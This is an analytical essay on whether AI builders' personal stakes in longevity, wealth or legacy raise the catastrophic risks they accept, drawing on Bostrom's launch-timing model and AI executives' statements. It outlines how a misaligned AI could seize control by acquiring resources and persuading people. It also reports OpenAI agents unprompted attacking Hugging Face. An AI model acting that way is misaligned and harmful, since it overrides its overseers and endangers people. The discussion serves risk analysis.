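# Personal stakes in near-term AGI benefits and AI builders' willingness to take catastrophic risks

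## Two ways a personal stake can make a risk acceptable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known companies trying to build it, and executives at all three have said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction, as Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* documents. People who lead this work may also hope it will bring them a much longer life, great wealth or a place in history. A personal stake is a benefit that a decision-maker expects to enjoy in their own lifetime, or to their reputation, if AGI succeeds. It can make them willing to accept more risk, or make the risk look smaller to them than it is.

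### What AGI is, and what could go wrong

There is no agreed test for AGI. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", one of many definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). The same paper cites press reports that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defines AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the mental versatility of a well-educated adult as its standard. These differences matter a good deal for forecasting when AGI will arrive, but less for judging whether the risk is worth taking, which is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom declines to fix precise definitions in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

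Catastrophe means human extinction or something comparably bad, such as a permanent loss of human control over the future. AI researchers call a person's estimate of its probability their p(doom), but these estimates do not all refer to the same event. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. That category is vaguer than extinction and probably wider. Axios also notes that "doom" can cover people using AI to make biological weapons as well as AI systems escaping human control.

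The mathematician Olle Häggström sets out the usual argument for loss of control in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). Evolution is unlikely to have produced the highest possible intelligence, and thinking does not seem to require a biological brain, so people could probably build a machine far better than themselves at the skills needed to gain power over the world, and might do so fairly soon. Unless they also solve alignment, the problem of giving the machine goals that fit human interests, it may pursue other goals at human expense. This would not require malice, because staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any goal. The machine could also do harm without robots, by acting through the internet or persuading people to act for it.

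Häggström considers the claim about timing much more debatable than the claim that such a machine is possible. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Hubinger says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though he calls the risk from current models low. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* reports critics' objection that extinction scenarios depend on enormous assumptions about future capabilities and distract from present harms such as scams and disinformation. The heads of several other large technology companies have dismissed the danger outright. A low estimate of the risk is therefore not, on its own, a sign that someone's hopes have distorted their judgement.

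### The decision rule

Someone deciding whether to keep building AGI can compare their estimated risk with their risk limit. The estimated risk is how likely they think a catastrophe is. The risk limit is the highest probability of catastrophe at which they would still go ahead, given what they value. They go ahead when the estimated risk is below the limit.

The limit depends on how the person values three outcomes. Let *S* be the value they place on success, *D* the value they place on catastrophe, and *N* the value of whatever happens if they do not go ahead. If catastrophe has probability *p*, going ahead is worth (1 − *p*)*S* + *pD* on average. This exceeds *N* when

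*p* < (*S* − *N*) / (*S* − *D*),

and the right-hand side is the risk limit. Suppose that a person scores catastrophe at 0 and not going ahead at 100. A limit of 5% then means that they score success at about 105. A limit of 60% means that they score it at 250.

*N* can also be the value of a world in which someone else builds AGI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that people there believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must build it themselves. For someone who thinks a careless rival would otherwise build AGI first, *N* is low and the limit is therefore high, even if they expect no personal gain.

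Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, proposed calling this risk limit one's "Faust parameter" and put his own at 2%, on the grounds that AI might save humanity from other threats. Häggström points out that it would be a mistake to apply such a limit separately to each new model, so it has to cover AI development as a whole. If each release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

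Medicine has a close counterpart in the standard gamble, a method in which researchers ask patients to imagine living in a given state of poor health for the rest of their lives, then offer an imaginary treatment that either restores full health or kills them at once. *Developing a Valuation Function for the Preference-Based Multiple Sclerosis Index* used this method to find the highest risk of death each patient would accept. The risk people accept depends on what they stand to gain. In *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care*, patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, who were willing to trade risk for benefit would accept up to an 8% chance of dying from treatment for two more years without relapse. *Reassessing the approach to informed consent* found that adults with the inherited blood disorder thalassemia accepted a 30% risk of death from a transplant,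 while physicians accepted 20%. The paper attributes the higher tolerance of seriously ill people to their stronger motive to recover. This explanation doesn't require patients to misjudge the odds, but the comparison is imperfect because the physicians would not have faced the risk themselves.

A personal stake can affect someone building AGI in the same way. If success would give them something they badly want, *S* rises and the limit rises with it, which is a matter of preference. Alternatively, the hope of success can lead them into an error that psychologists call motivated reasoning, in which they read the evidence too favourably and estimate a lower risk than it supports.

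Preference and error are a little harder to separate than the formula implies, because *S* includes a forecast. A person who expects AGI to give them a thousand more years may be overestimating, in which case their limit is too high by their own standards. Bostrom allows for this when he notes that people may disagree about both how good life after AGI would be and how risky AGI is.

### Three builders

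Three invented builders show how the rule works. All of them go ahead.

| Builder | Risk the evidence supports | Estimated risk | Risk limit | Would go ahead on the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 2% | 5% | Yes |
| B | 25% | 25% | 60% | Yes |
| C | 25% | 2% | 5% | No |

Only C is mistaken. C would refuse any risk above 5%, but the evidence supports 25%, so C is taking a gamble that C's own values rule out. If C accepted the evidence, C ought to stop. The same evidence would make no difference to B, who already believes the risk is 25% and finds it acceptable. Anyone who wants B to stop has to argue about values, or about B's right to take this gamble on behalf of others.

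B may well be wronging those others. With about eight billion people alive, a 25% chance of killing everyone amounts to two billion deaths on average, and almost none of those people have agreed to the risk. Häggström compares the situation to a taxi ride in which the driver asks the passengers whether to jump an opening bridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Those passengers can at least say no, whereas B is like a driver who calculates the odds correctly and jumps without asking. Bostrom prefers to compare building superintelligence with risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which does explain how a rational person could have a high limit. But a surgical patient normally risks only their own life, while B is risking everyone's. A may be wronging others too, even if the 2% estimate is accurate, because a 2% risk still amounts to 160 million deaths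 on average.

A and C are hard to tell apart from outside because each sincerely reports an estimate of 2% and a limit of 5%, then goes ahead. They differ in whether the evidence supports the 2% estimate. The table gives the risk that the evidence supports, but with real AI systems outsiders cannot simply look it up. Häggström says that there are no reliable estimates of the probability that a new model causes a catastrophe.

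A real person could also combine B's preferences with C's error. Suppose the evidence supports 25% and, without any personal stake, a builder would have a limit of 5%. The prospect of a longer life raises the limit to 15% and lowers the builder's estimate to 10%. The builder now goes ahead, although neither change would have been enough alone, because an estimate of 25% exceeds a limit of 15% and an estimate of 10% exceeds a limit of 5%. Attributing such a decision entirely to preference or entirely to bias would be wrong.

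### Which benefit, and whose

Longer life is the stake that depends most on timing. Bostrom describes superintelligence developing therapies that restore old people to youthful health. In one simple calculation, he finds that launching superintelligence would lengthen expected life at any risk of extinction below 97%. Someone who dies before the therapies arrive gets nothing from them, so an old or sick builder has a reason to hurry that a young and healthy one lacks.

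*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner should tolerate in exchange for abundance, the wealth that very fast economic growth would bring. Such a planner considers the gain to society, while a company founder with a large shareholding also has a private gain to consider.

Legacy is the hope of being the person who built AGI, or one of them. A rival's success would not satisfy this hope, but it could satisfy the other stakes. For example, a new drug would work on a founder whichever company's AI discovered it. Bostrom mentions "glory, profit, influence" as idiosyncratic reasons for wanting to speed things up. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, suspects that glory and ambition motivate Amodei more than commercial incentives do, though this is speculation.

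A stake in one's own life is also different from a stake in other people's. About 170,000 people die every day, on Bostrom's figures, and a builder might hurry for their sake, or for a sick parent's, while expecting little personal benefit. Concern for others can also favour delay. An old person with a beloved grandchild may prefer a later and safer launch than self-interest alone would recommend. Bostrom thinks these family concerns roughly cancel out across the population, but they may not for any one person. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) adds that having children matters because anyone who is not purely selfish can partly offset the prospect of their own death by leaving descendants, and extinction removes that consolation. A purely selfish person loses about as much by dying in an extinction as by dying in any other way.

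*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* assumes that waiting makes a superintelligent system safer to deploy, but that each year of waiting exposes humanity to other causes of extinction. The greatest deployment risk worth taking is *λ*/(*λ* + *δ*), where *λ* is the yearly risk from those other causes and *δ* is the yearly rate at which deployment risk falls. If *λ* is 0.1% and *δ* is 10%, the greatest acceptable risk is about 1%. People who care mainly about their own survival will use a larger *λ*, since they can die in many ways that leave humanity intact. A yearly death risk of 1% raises the acceptable risk to about 9%, even if their beliefs about AI stay the same.

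How bad extinction would be also depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters only for its effects on people who already exist or who will exist whatever we do. Extinction is then bad because of what it does to those people, and the loss of later generations who might have lived does not make it worse.

On an impersonal view, the lives of people who might exist later also count, so the loss from extinction includes the whole human future as well as everyone now alive.

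A person-affecting view gives weight to the interests of all eight billion people alive, so a builder who considers only their own gain is not following it. Counting future people as well can still make the expected loss far larger. In Häggström's example, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 8,000 lives if only people now alive count. The figure rises to 10 billion if one includes the 10<sup>16</sup> people who could live on Earth in future, an estimate of Bostrom's that Häggström calls conservative.

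## What AI leaders have said and done about living longer

Most of the public evidence on whether AI leaders hope to live longer themselves consists of statements, which are easy to make and may be aimed at investors, employees or regulators. Spending is better evidence, although $10,000 means less to a very rich person than to most people. Their decisions about how fast to build AI bear most directly on the risks they accept. It also matters whether they have their own lives in mind or other people's.

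### Dario Amodei

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*, Amodei's father died in 2006 of a disease for which researchers found a cure a few years later, raising the recovery rate from 50% to 95%. Amodei calls the death a driving force behind his stance on AI. He also says he gets "very angry" when people call him a doomer who wants to slow development, because he understands the technology's benefits. His father's death explains why delay in medicine matters so much to him, though his father can no longer benefit from AI.

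In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says that he feels the urgency personally and that he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published two months later, he recalls starting out as a biologist in the hope of treating diseases, including some that had affected "my family and me", and moving into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually speed up that work more than anything else. Because existing medicine treated his cancer, these statements are stronger evidence that he values medical progress than that he expects to need AI to survive.

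His forecasts about lifespan are more ambitious. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) suggests that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, which could double the human lifespan to about 150. He reasons that life expectancy roughly doubled during the twentieth century, so another doubling would continue the trend. People alive today might then survive long enough to benefit from further advances and live as long as they want, though he cautions that biology may not allow it.

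The comparison with the twentieth century is weak because much of the gain in life expectancy then came from preventing deaths in infancy and childhood, while a lifespan of 150 would require slowing ageing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei tends to assert AI's great potential at the start of his essays without arguing for it. Amodei's forecast covers everyone, and he was not stating what he wants for himself, though he was 41 when he published it and would be among the people who benefit if it came true.

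### Sam Altman

The main evidence about Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is his spending. Antonio Regalado reported in MIT Technology Review in 2023 that Altman had put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten years to healthy human life. Altman had also put $375 million into Helion, a nuclear fusion company, and said the two investments had taken essentially all his liquid wealth. The Retro investment is a serious commitment to longevity research, though he put about twice as much into fusion. A successful treatment could lengthen Altman's own life, help a great many other people and make him money, and the investment alone does not show which of these he cared about most. OpenAI has since worked with Retro on an AI model for redesigning the proteins that turn ordinary cells into stem cells, so his interests in AI and ageing overlap.

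Altman also made a smaller payment that was more clearly about his own survival. In 2018 Regalado reported that Altman was one of 25 people who had each paid a $10,000 deposit to join a waiting list at Nectome. The start-up proposed to preserve the brains of terminally ill customers with embalming chemicals, a procedure that would kill them, in the hope that later technology could recover their memories. Altman told Regalado he assumed his brain would be uploaded to the cloud.

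The deposit is limited evidence about Altman's motives. It was refundable, and he had a professional reason to support Nectome, which had been through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran at the time. Preservation would also make a fast AI timetable less urgent. Someone who trusts that future technology could restore a person from a stored brain loses less by dying before superintelligence arrives than someone who expects death to be final. The deposit is still good evidence that Altman had taken an interest in surviving death, but not that he wants to hurry AI for that reason.

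### Demis Hassabis, Ray Kurzweil and Larry Page

Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told CBS's *60 Minutes* in 2025 that AI might help to end disease, perhaps within a decade or so. He also founded Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of DeepMind that uses AI to design drugs. Both the statement and the company concern patients in general. Isomorphic is also a commercial business, so its founding is little evidence of whether Hassabis wants to extend his own life.

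The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil is much more direct. He has argued for decades that people, himself included, should try to stay alive until medicine can keep them alive indefinitely. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects that from roughly the early 2030s, medical progress will add at least a year, every year, to the life expectancy of people who look after themselves. In the meantime, he has taken large numbers of supplements and arranged for the cryonics organisation Alcor to freeze his body if he dies first. Kurzweil has worked at Google since 2012 but does not run an AI company, so his example shows only that someone prominent in the field openly admits to this motive.

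Google founded and funded Calico, a company that studies ageing, in 2013, when Larry Page was Google's chief executive. Page told *Time* that year that curing cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy. He was arguing about which research would help the population most, and the remark does not show how long he would like to live himself.

| Person | Item | Kind of evidence | Whose life it concerns |
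|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | His father's death | Statement | His father's |
| Amodei | His early-stage cancer | Statement | His own |
| Amodei | Forecast of a lifespan of about 150 | Statement | Everyone's |
| Altman | $180 million for Retro Biosciences | Spending | Everyone's, including his own |
| Altman | $10,000 deposit with Nectome | Spending | His own |
| Hassabis | Prediction that AI could end disease | Statement | Everyone's |
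| Kurzweil | Supplements and cryonics | Spending | His own |
| Page | Google's founding of Calico | Company spending | Everyone's |

### The September 2026 call for a slower pace

None of these items is a decision about how fast to build AI. The best-documented evidence about such decisions begins in September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly.

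Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had started to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and he worried that it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He argues that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if companies used the time to improve alignment. He does not propose halting training.

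His plan has three steps. AI companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would try to extend coordination to authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this step lets outsiders check what Anthropic does, but slowing down depended on other companies and governments.

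Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". Neither man fully endorsed the plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Hassabis also expressed support, while President Trump rejected a slowdown (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

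These were only statements, but Anthropic's conduct became easier to judge on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, from November to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) puts the delay at six weeks or more and reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work. The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

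Amodei had accepted a delay before. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because of doubts about safety.

Several critics found the new measures far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens them to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Anthropic also released two new frontier models and went public that November (*Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report).

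How much a delay matters to someone personally depends heavily on its length. US life tables give a man in his early forties roughly a 0.3% chance of dying within a year, or about one in 3,000 over six weeks. Amodei could therefore hope for a much longer life and still agree to a six-week delay at almost no risk to himself.

### What a delay would cost the sick

A slower pace could harm other people much more. If AI will eventually cure diseases that are now fatal, a delay means that some patients will die who would otherwise have lived. Amodei's father died of an illness that became treatable a few years later, although AI played no part in that case.

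Amodei acknowledges in general terms that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves it in the hands of authoritarian powers, but he also writes that building it too fast is reckless. He keeps to this position in his later essay, where he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the benefits people would lose, but still wants companies to slow down.

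At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year. Even if AI could prevent every death as soon as it arrived, delaying it would therefore lead to at most about 62 million deaths over one year, or 124 million over two. In a population of eight billion, those are the expected deaths from extinction risks of 0.8% and 1.6%. Counting only people now alive, a two-year delay would save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 1.6 percentage points. Amodei expects a delay of that length to reduce the risk greatly, so his proposal is consistent with taking the sick seriously. Counting years of life lost instead of deaths would make a difference, because most people who die of disease are old.

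The harm from delay is probably well below that ceiling, because accidents and violence account for some deaths and no treatment reaches everyone at once. *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* adds that cancer research depends on biological experiments and clinical trials, which cannot run at the speed of a computer, and that researchers have yet to take full advantage of existing systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. If trials hold up a treatment, having a more capable model two years earlier may bring the treatment forward by much less than two years. Medical researchers could also keep using existing AI while companies slowed work on new models. But if Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in biology in a decade is right, these obstacles matter less and delay does more harm.

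### Does fear of death drive the race?

People sometimes claim that AI leaders are racing because they are afraid of dying, and there is some evidence for this. Kurzweil says openly that he wants to live indefinitely, Altman put down a deposit to have his brain preserved, and Amodei connects his sense of urgency with his own and his family's illnesses. But Kurzweil does not set the pace at any leading company, and we can't infer from Altman's deposit or Amodei's history how much risk either man would accept to live longer.

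Musk is the clearest counterexample. In a 2022 interview with Mathias Döpfner, the head of the publisher Axel Springer, he said that he was not afraid of dying and that death would be a relief. He also opposed trying to make people live for a very long time, saying that society would stagnate because most people never change their minds. He founded an AI company the following year. People do misreport their fears, but a wish for a longer life is at least not needed to explain why someone would join the AI race.

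There are other possible explanations for the rest of the industry too. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) emphasises money, noting that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. His companion post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), adds that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the sale. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, an interview from before the September essay, Amodei said that rival countries and the vast amount of capital behind AI made a pause impossible. These pressures would remain even if no chief executive cared about avoiding death.

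A selfish wish to live longer is compatible with the September statements' calls for a slower pace, particularly among the relatively young people who run these companies, because an AI catastrophe could kill them too. For a man in his early forties, such as Altman or Amodei, a year's delay carries about a 0.3% chance of dying before any new treatment arrives. If the delay lowers the chance of a fatal catastrophe by more than about 0.3 percentage points, it improves his own prospects of a very long life. Kurzweil, at 78, has about a 5% chance of dying within a year, so he would need a much larger reduction in risk to benefit from the delay.

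The September statements count against the cruder claim that AI leaders want the technology as soon as possible, whatever the danger. But this evidence is limited, because Altman and Musk gave up very little by endorsing a slower pace, and Amodei made most of the slowdown conditional on what others did.

### The argument from taboo

Someone who believes that the wish for immortality is a major motive can answer that the record is thin because the wish is taboo. A chief executive who admitted to risking other people's lives to extend his or her own would look selfish, and perhaps foolish. If that is right, AI leaders would keep quiet about the wish and talk about patients instead.

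There is some evidence for the premise. Amodei explains that he avoids a "sci-fi" tone when discussing AI's benefits, such as talk of uploaded minds, because it makes people take the subject less seriously. He also dislikes hearing leaders talk like prophets bringing their people to salvation, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he objects to thinking about AI's dangers in a quasi-religious way. So at least one chief executive sees a drawback in talking about AI in these terms, though he gives no sign of concealing a private hope. The taboo is clearly not absolute, since Amodei forecasts a lifespan of 150 in the same essay where he explains why he avoids a sci-fi tone, Kurzweil has written several books on the subject, and Altman discussed uploading his brain with a reporter.

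A strong enough taboo makes silence almost useless as evidence. Suppose a given leader is equally likely to have or not have a strong wish to live indefinitely, and that nobody without the wish claims to have it. If only 20% of those with the wish would keep quiet about it, a leader's silence should lower our estimate that they have it from 50% to about 17%. If 90% would keep quiet, it should lower the estimate only to about 47%. Silence is then very weak evidence against the wish and no evidence for it, and the taboo also prevents the admissions that might have proved it.

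A believer can take an admission as direct evidence of a wish to live longer, silence as a sign that the leader is hiding it, and a denial like Musk's as a sign that he is hiding it more carefully. No statement could then count against the claim, so we learn nothing about the leaders from it.

The most plausible version of the argument is narrower. AI leaders may feel free to say that everyone could live longer, but not how much they want this for themselves. Amodei's and Hassabis's public statements about curing disease fit this explanation quite well, but they also fit a sincere concern for patients. Telling the two apart would take evidence that leaders did not produce for an audience, such as private correspondence released in a lawsuit, or a change in how fast a leader wanted to develop AI after receiving a serious diagnosis.

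## How much risk a longer life would justify

We can't easily know how much AI leaders want to live longer, but we can calculate how much risk such a wish would justify. In the most detailed attempt, Bostrom asks when people should launch superintelligence if all that matters is how long and how well those now alive will live. He finds that launching it at a very high risk of extinction can be better than never launching it. However, most of his paper concerns the choice between launching now and launching later, where the acceptable risk is much lower.

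### The surgery analogy

Bostrom thinks AI development is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, a comparison sometimes made by people who want to halt it. He imagines a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who would probably live several more months without an operation. The risk of dying on any particular day is small, but it accumulates. An operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, and if it succeeds, the patient gains many years of better health.

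In this analogy, ageing is the heart disease. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, most of them within a few decades, so refusing the operation isn't safe either.

The patient also has to decide when to have the operation. If a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available, waiting may be better, depending on how long the patient can expect to survive. The analogy is misleading here for most people, because the imagined patient has only months to live. A healthy person of 40 is more like someone with a slow disease that will probably not kill them for decades, who can wait several years for a better surgeon.

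### A limit of 97%

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that without it, people would live another 40 years on average, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. At that constant rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average.

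If launching carries a risk *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below about 97%. In the earlier notation, *S* is 1,400, *N* is 40 and *D* is 0.

The figure of 1,400 years looks fanciful, and Bostrom told one reader he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate the point. The limit would still be 90% if success gave people only 400 years. It would be 33% if they would live 60 more years instead of 40, and 67% if those years would also be twice as good as life now.

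Two other assumptions matter more, and one is that death is the worst possible outcome. A reader objected that AI could leave large numbers of people in permanent servitude, particularly if it obeyed only a powerful few. If a catastrophe were bad enough to cancel out 1,400 years of good life, *D* would be −1,400 and the limit would fall to about 49%.

The other assumption is that everyone would receive the new medicine. Suppose someone has only a 1% chance of getting it and would otherwise live 40 more years. Success would then give them about 54 years on average, so their limit is about 25%. The head of an AI company is much more likely to get the treatment than most of the people whose lives are at risk. A builder's limit could therefore be far higher than theirs, even if everyone wanted a longer life equally.

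In reply to another critic, Bostrom said the calculation shows only that, under its assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%. He denied that it shows a 97% risk to be acceptable.

### Choosing a launch date

Bostrom then allows people to choose when to launch. Before the launch they face a yearly death risk of *m*₀, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5%, so that they live for 40 more years on average. After a successful launch the yearly risk drops to *m*₁, which is 1/1,400. Safety research meanwhile lowers the risk of catastrophe by a constant proportion each year. If the risk starts at *p*₀, then after *t* years it is

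*p* = *p*₀e<sup>−*rt*</sup>.

When the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105.

The expected number of years a person has left is then

(1 − e<sup>−*m*₀*t*</sup>)/*m*₀ + e<sup>−*m*₀*t*</sup>(1 − *p*)/*m*₁.

The first term is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second term is their chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years they would gain.

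Waiting a little longer raises this total as long as

*pr* > *m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁.

On the left is the reduction in risk that a year of waiting buys. On the right is the chance of dying during that year and so missing a launch that would have succeeded. The small deduction *m*₁ is there because a person who waits also gets to live through the year, which is worth 1/1,400 of the prize. When the two sides are equal, it is time to launch, and this gives the best wait:

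*T* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year. The row for 40 years below matches Bostrom's published figure, and the other two rows come from using his formula with different life expectancies.

| Expected years left | Yearly death risk | Highest risk at which to launch today | Best wait |
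|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 32% | None |
| 40 | 2.5% | 19% | About 8 months |
| 60 | 1.7% | 13% | About 4 years |

For someone with 40 years left, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 19% once they have the option of launching later and more safely. Their values and the risk of launching immediately haven't changed, but an immediate launch now has to be better than a later one as well as better than never launching.

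The same 19% threshold applies whatever the initial risk, so a higher starting risk means a longer wait. The best wait is 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50% and 13.8 years if it starts at 80%. If the risk starts at 5%, there is no reason to wait.

Very slow and very fast safety research can both shorten the best wait before launch. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk too little. If it falls by 50% a year, it is worth waiting 2.6 years, until the risk is a little over 3%. Very fast progress also shortens the wait, since most of the work is soon done. The longest waits occur when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but still worth waiting for. A reader who re-ran the model found that the published table wrongly gives a wait of 14 years for an initial risk of 95% falling by 1% a year.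 The formula confirms the reader's corrected figure of about 31 years.

Missing the best launch date by a few years also makes little difference in the model. With 40 years left, a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, a person can expect 1,120 more years if the launch is immediate. Waiting the optimal eight months adds less than one year, and waiting five years reduces the total to about 1,094, a loss of around 2%. The same reader calculated that people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations would wait 11 years and still expect to live about 1,008 more. Those willing to give up half would wait at least 28 years in every case that Bostrom considers. A builder who cares even slightly about anything besides the lifespans of people now alive could therefore prefer a much later launch.

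### Impatience, a better life and risk aversion

So far, a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as next year. Bostrom relaxes this assumption and adds two more refinements. The table gives his results when the risk falls by 10% a year, with each row adding a refinement to the one above.

| Assumptions | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Best wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
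| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for 3% less each year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years lose value as one has more of them | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Pure time preference means caring less about a benefit only because it comes later. At a rate of 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, while the 40 years that people would have anyway are worth about 18. If the only choice is to launch immediately or never, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 44%. People who discount the future in this way have less to gain from a risky launch and are more willing to wait for the risk to fall.

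A better life after success has the opposite effect, because an impatient person who expects life to improve greatly wants the improvement soon. When the improvement is large enough, a stronger time preference becomes a reason to launch earlier.

The prospect of a better life after success justifies more risk only up to a limit. With a 3% time preference and 10% yearly safety progress, even an infinitely good life after success would not justify launching immediately at a risk above about 34%. If life after success is worth vastly more than anything in present life, the decision depends almost entirely on the chance of reaching it, and waiting can improve that chance.

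Risk aversion over years of life means that ten more years are worth more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. Bostrom represents this with a curvature parameter, *γ*, and takes its central value of 0.26 from health economics studies. Curvature matters more in the economist Charles Jones's model of AI and wealth.

A person with a *γ* of 0.26 is fairly bold and would accept up to a 40% risk of immediate death for a chance to double their remaining lifespan. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a 50% risk on the same terms. If AI leaders would accept only a risk below 40% with their own lives, they should wait longer than the table suggests.

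Some people may hold what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that life beyond about 70 adds little because a person has by then had a full life. They would have much less to gain from superintelligence and would prefer a considerably later launch. He thinks the view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it, which future medicine might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their remaining time, but weaker evidence about whether anyone would still value life after a thousand years.

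### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The models above assume that people could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves steadily. Bostrom drops both assumptions in a more elaborate version, which separates the years before AGI exists from a possible pause between building it and deploying it widely. In the earlier period, researchers can make only moderate progress on safety because they do not yet have the system they need to make safe. Once they have it, they can run it under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails, and use it to help with their work. He expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

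He therefore advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it. In one scenario, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years after AGI exists, then 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which by my arithmetic lowers it to about 10.5%.

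The case for speed comes from comparing building AGI immediately with building it more slowly. Suppose that AGI would normally take another five years, and that safety research lowers the risk by 5% a year. Developers who take the five years and then pause for about nine months, the best length, launch at a risk of around 9.4%. If they could build AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years, they would launch four and a half years earlier, at a risk of about 10.5%. The extra years lower the risk by only about one percentage point, so in this scenario it is better to hurry.

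Almost all of this depends on the burst of progress. If studying a finished system turns out to be dangerous, or less informative than Bostrom expects, hurrying to build one loses its main advantage. The advice also requires developers to pause once they have built the system. Deploying AGI without a pause would carry the full 20% risk if it were built immediately, and about 15% if it were built after five years. Bostrom notes that the leading company is at most a few months ahead of its competitors, which leaves it little room for a pause of more than a year. A builder who uses his argument to justify speed now is relying on a promise to slow down later, when the rewards are closest and rivals are catching up.

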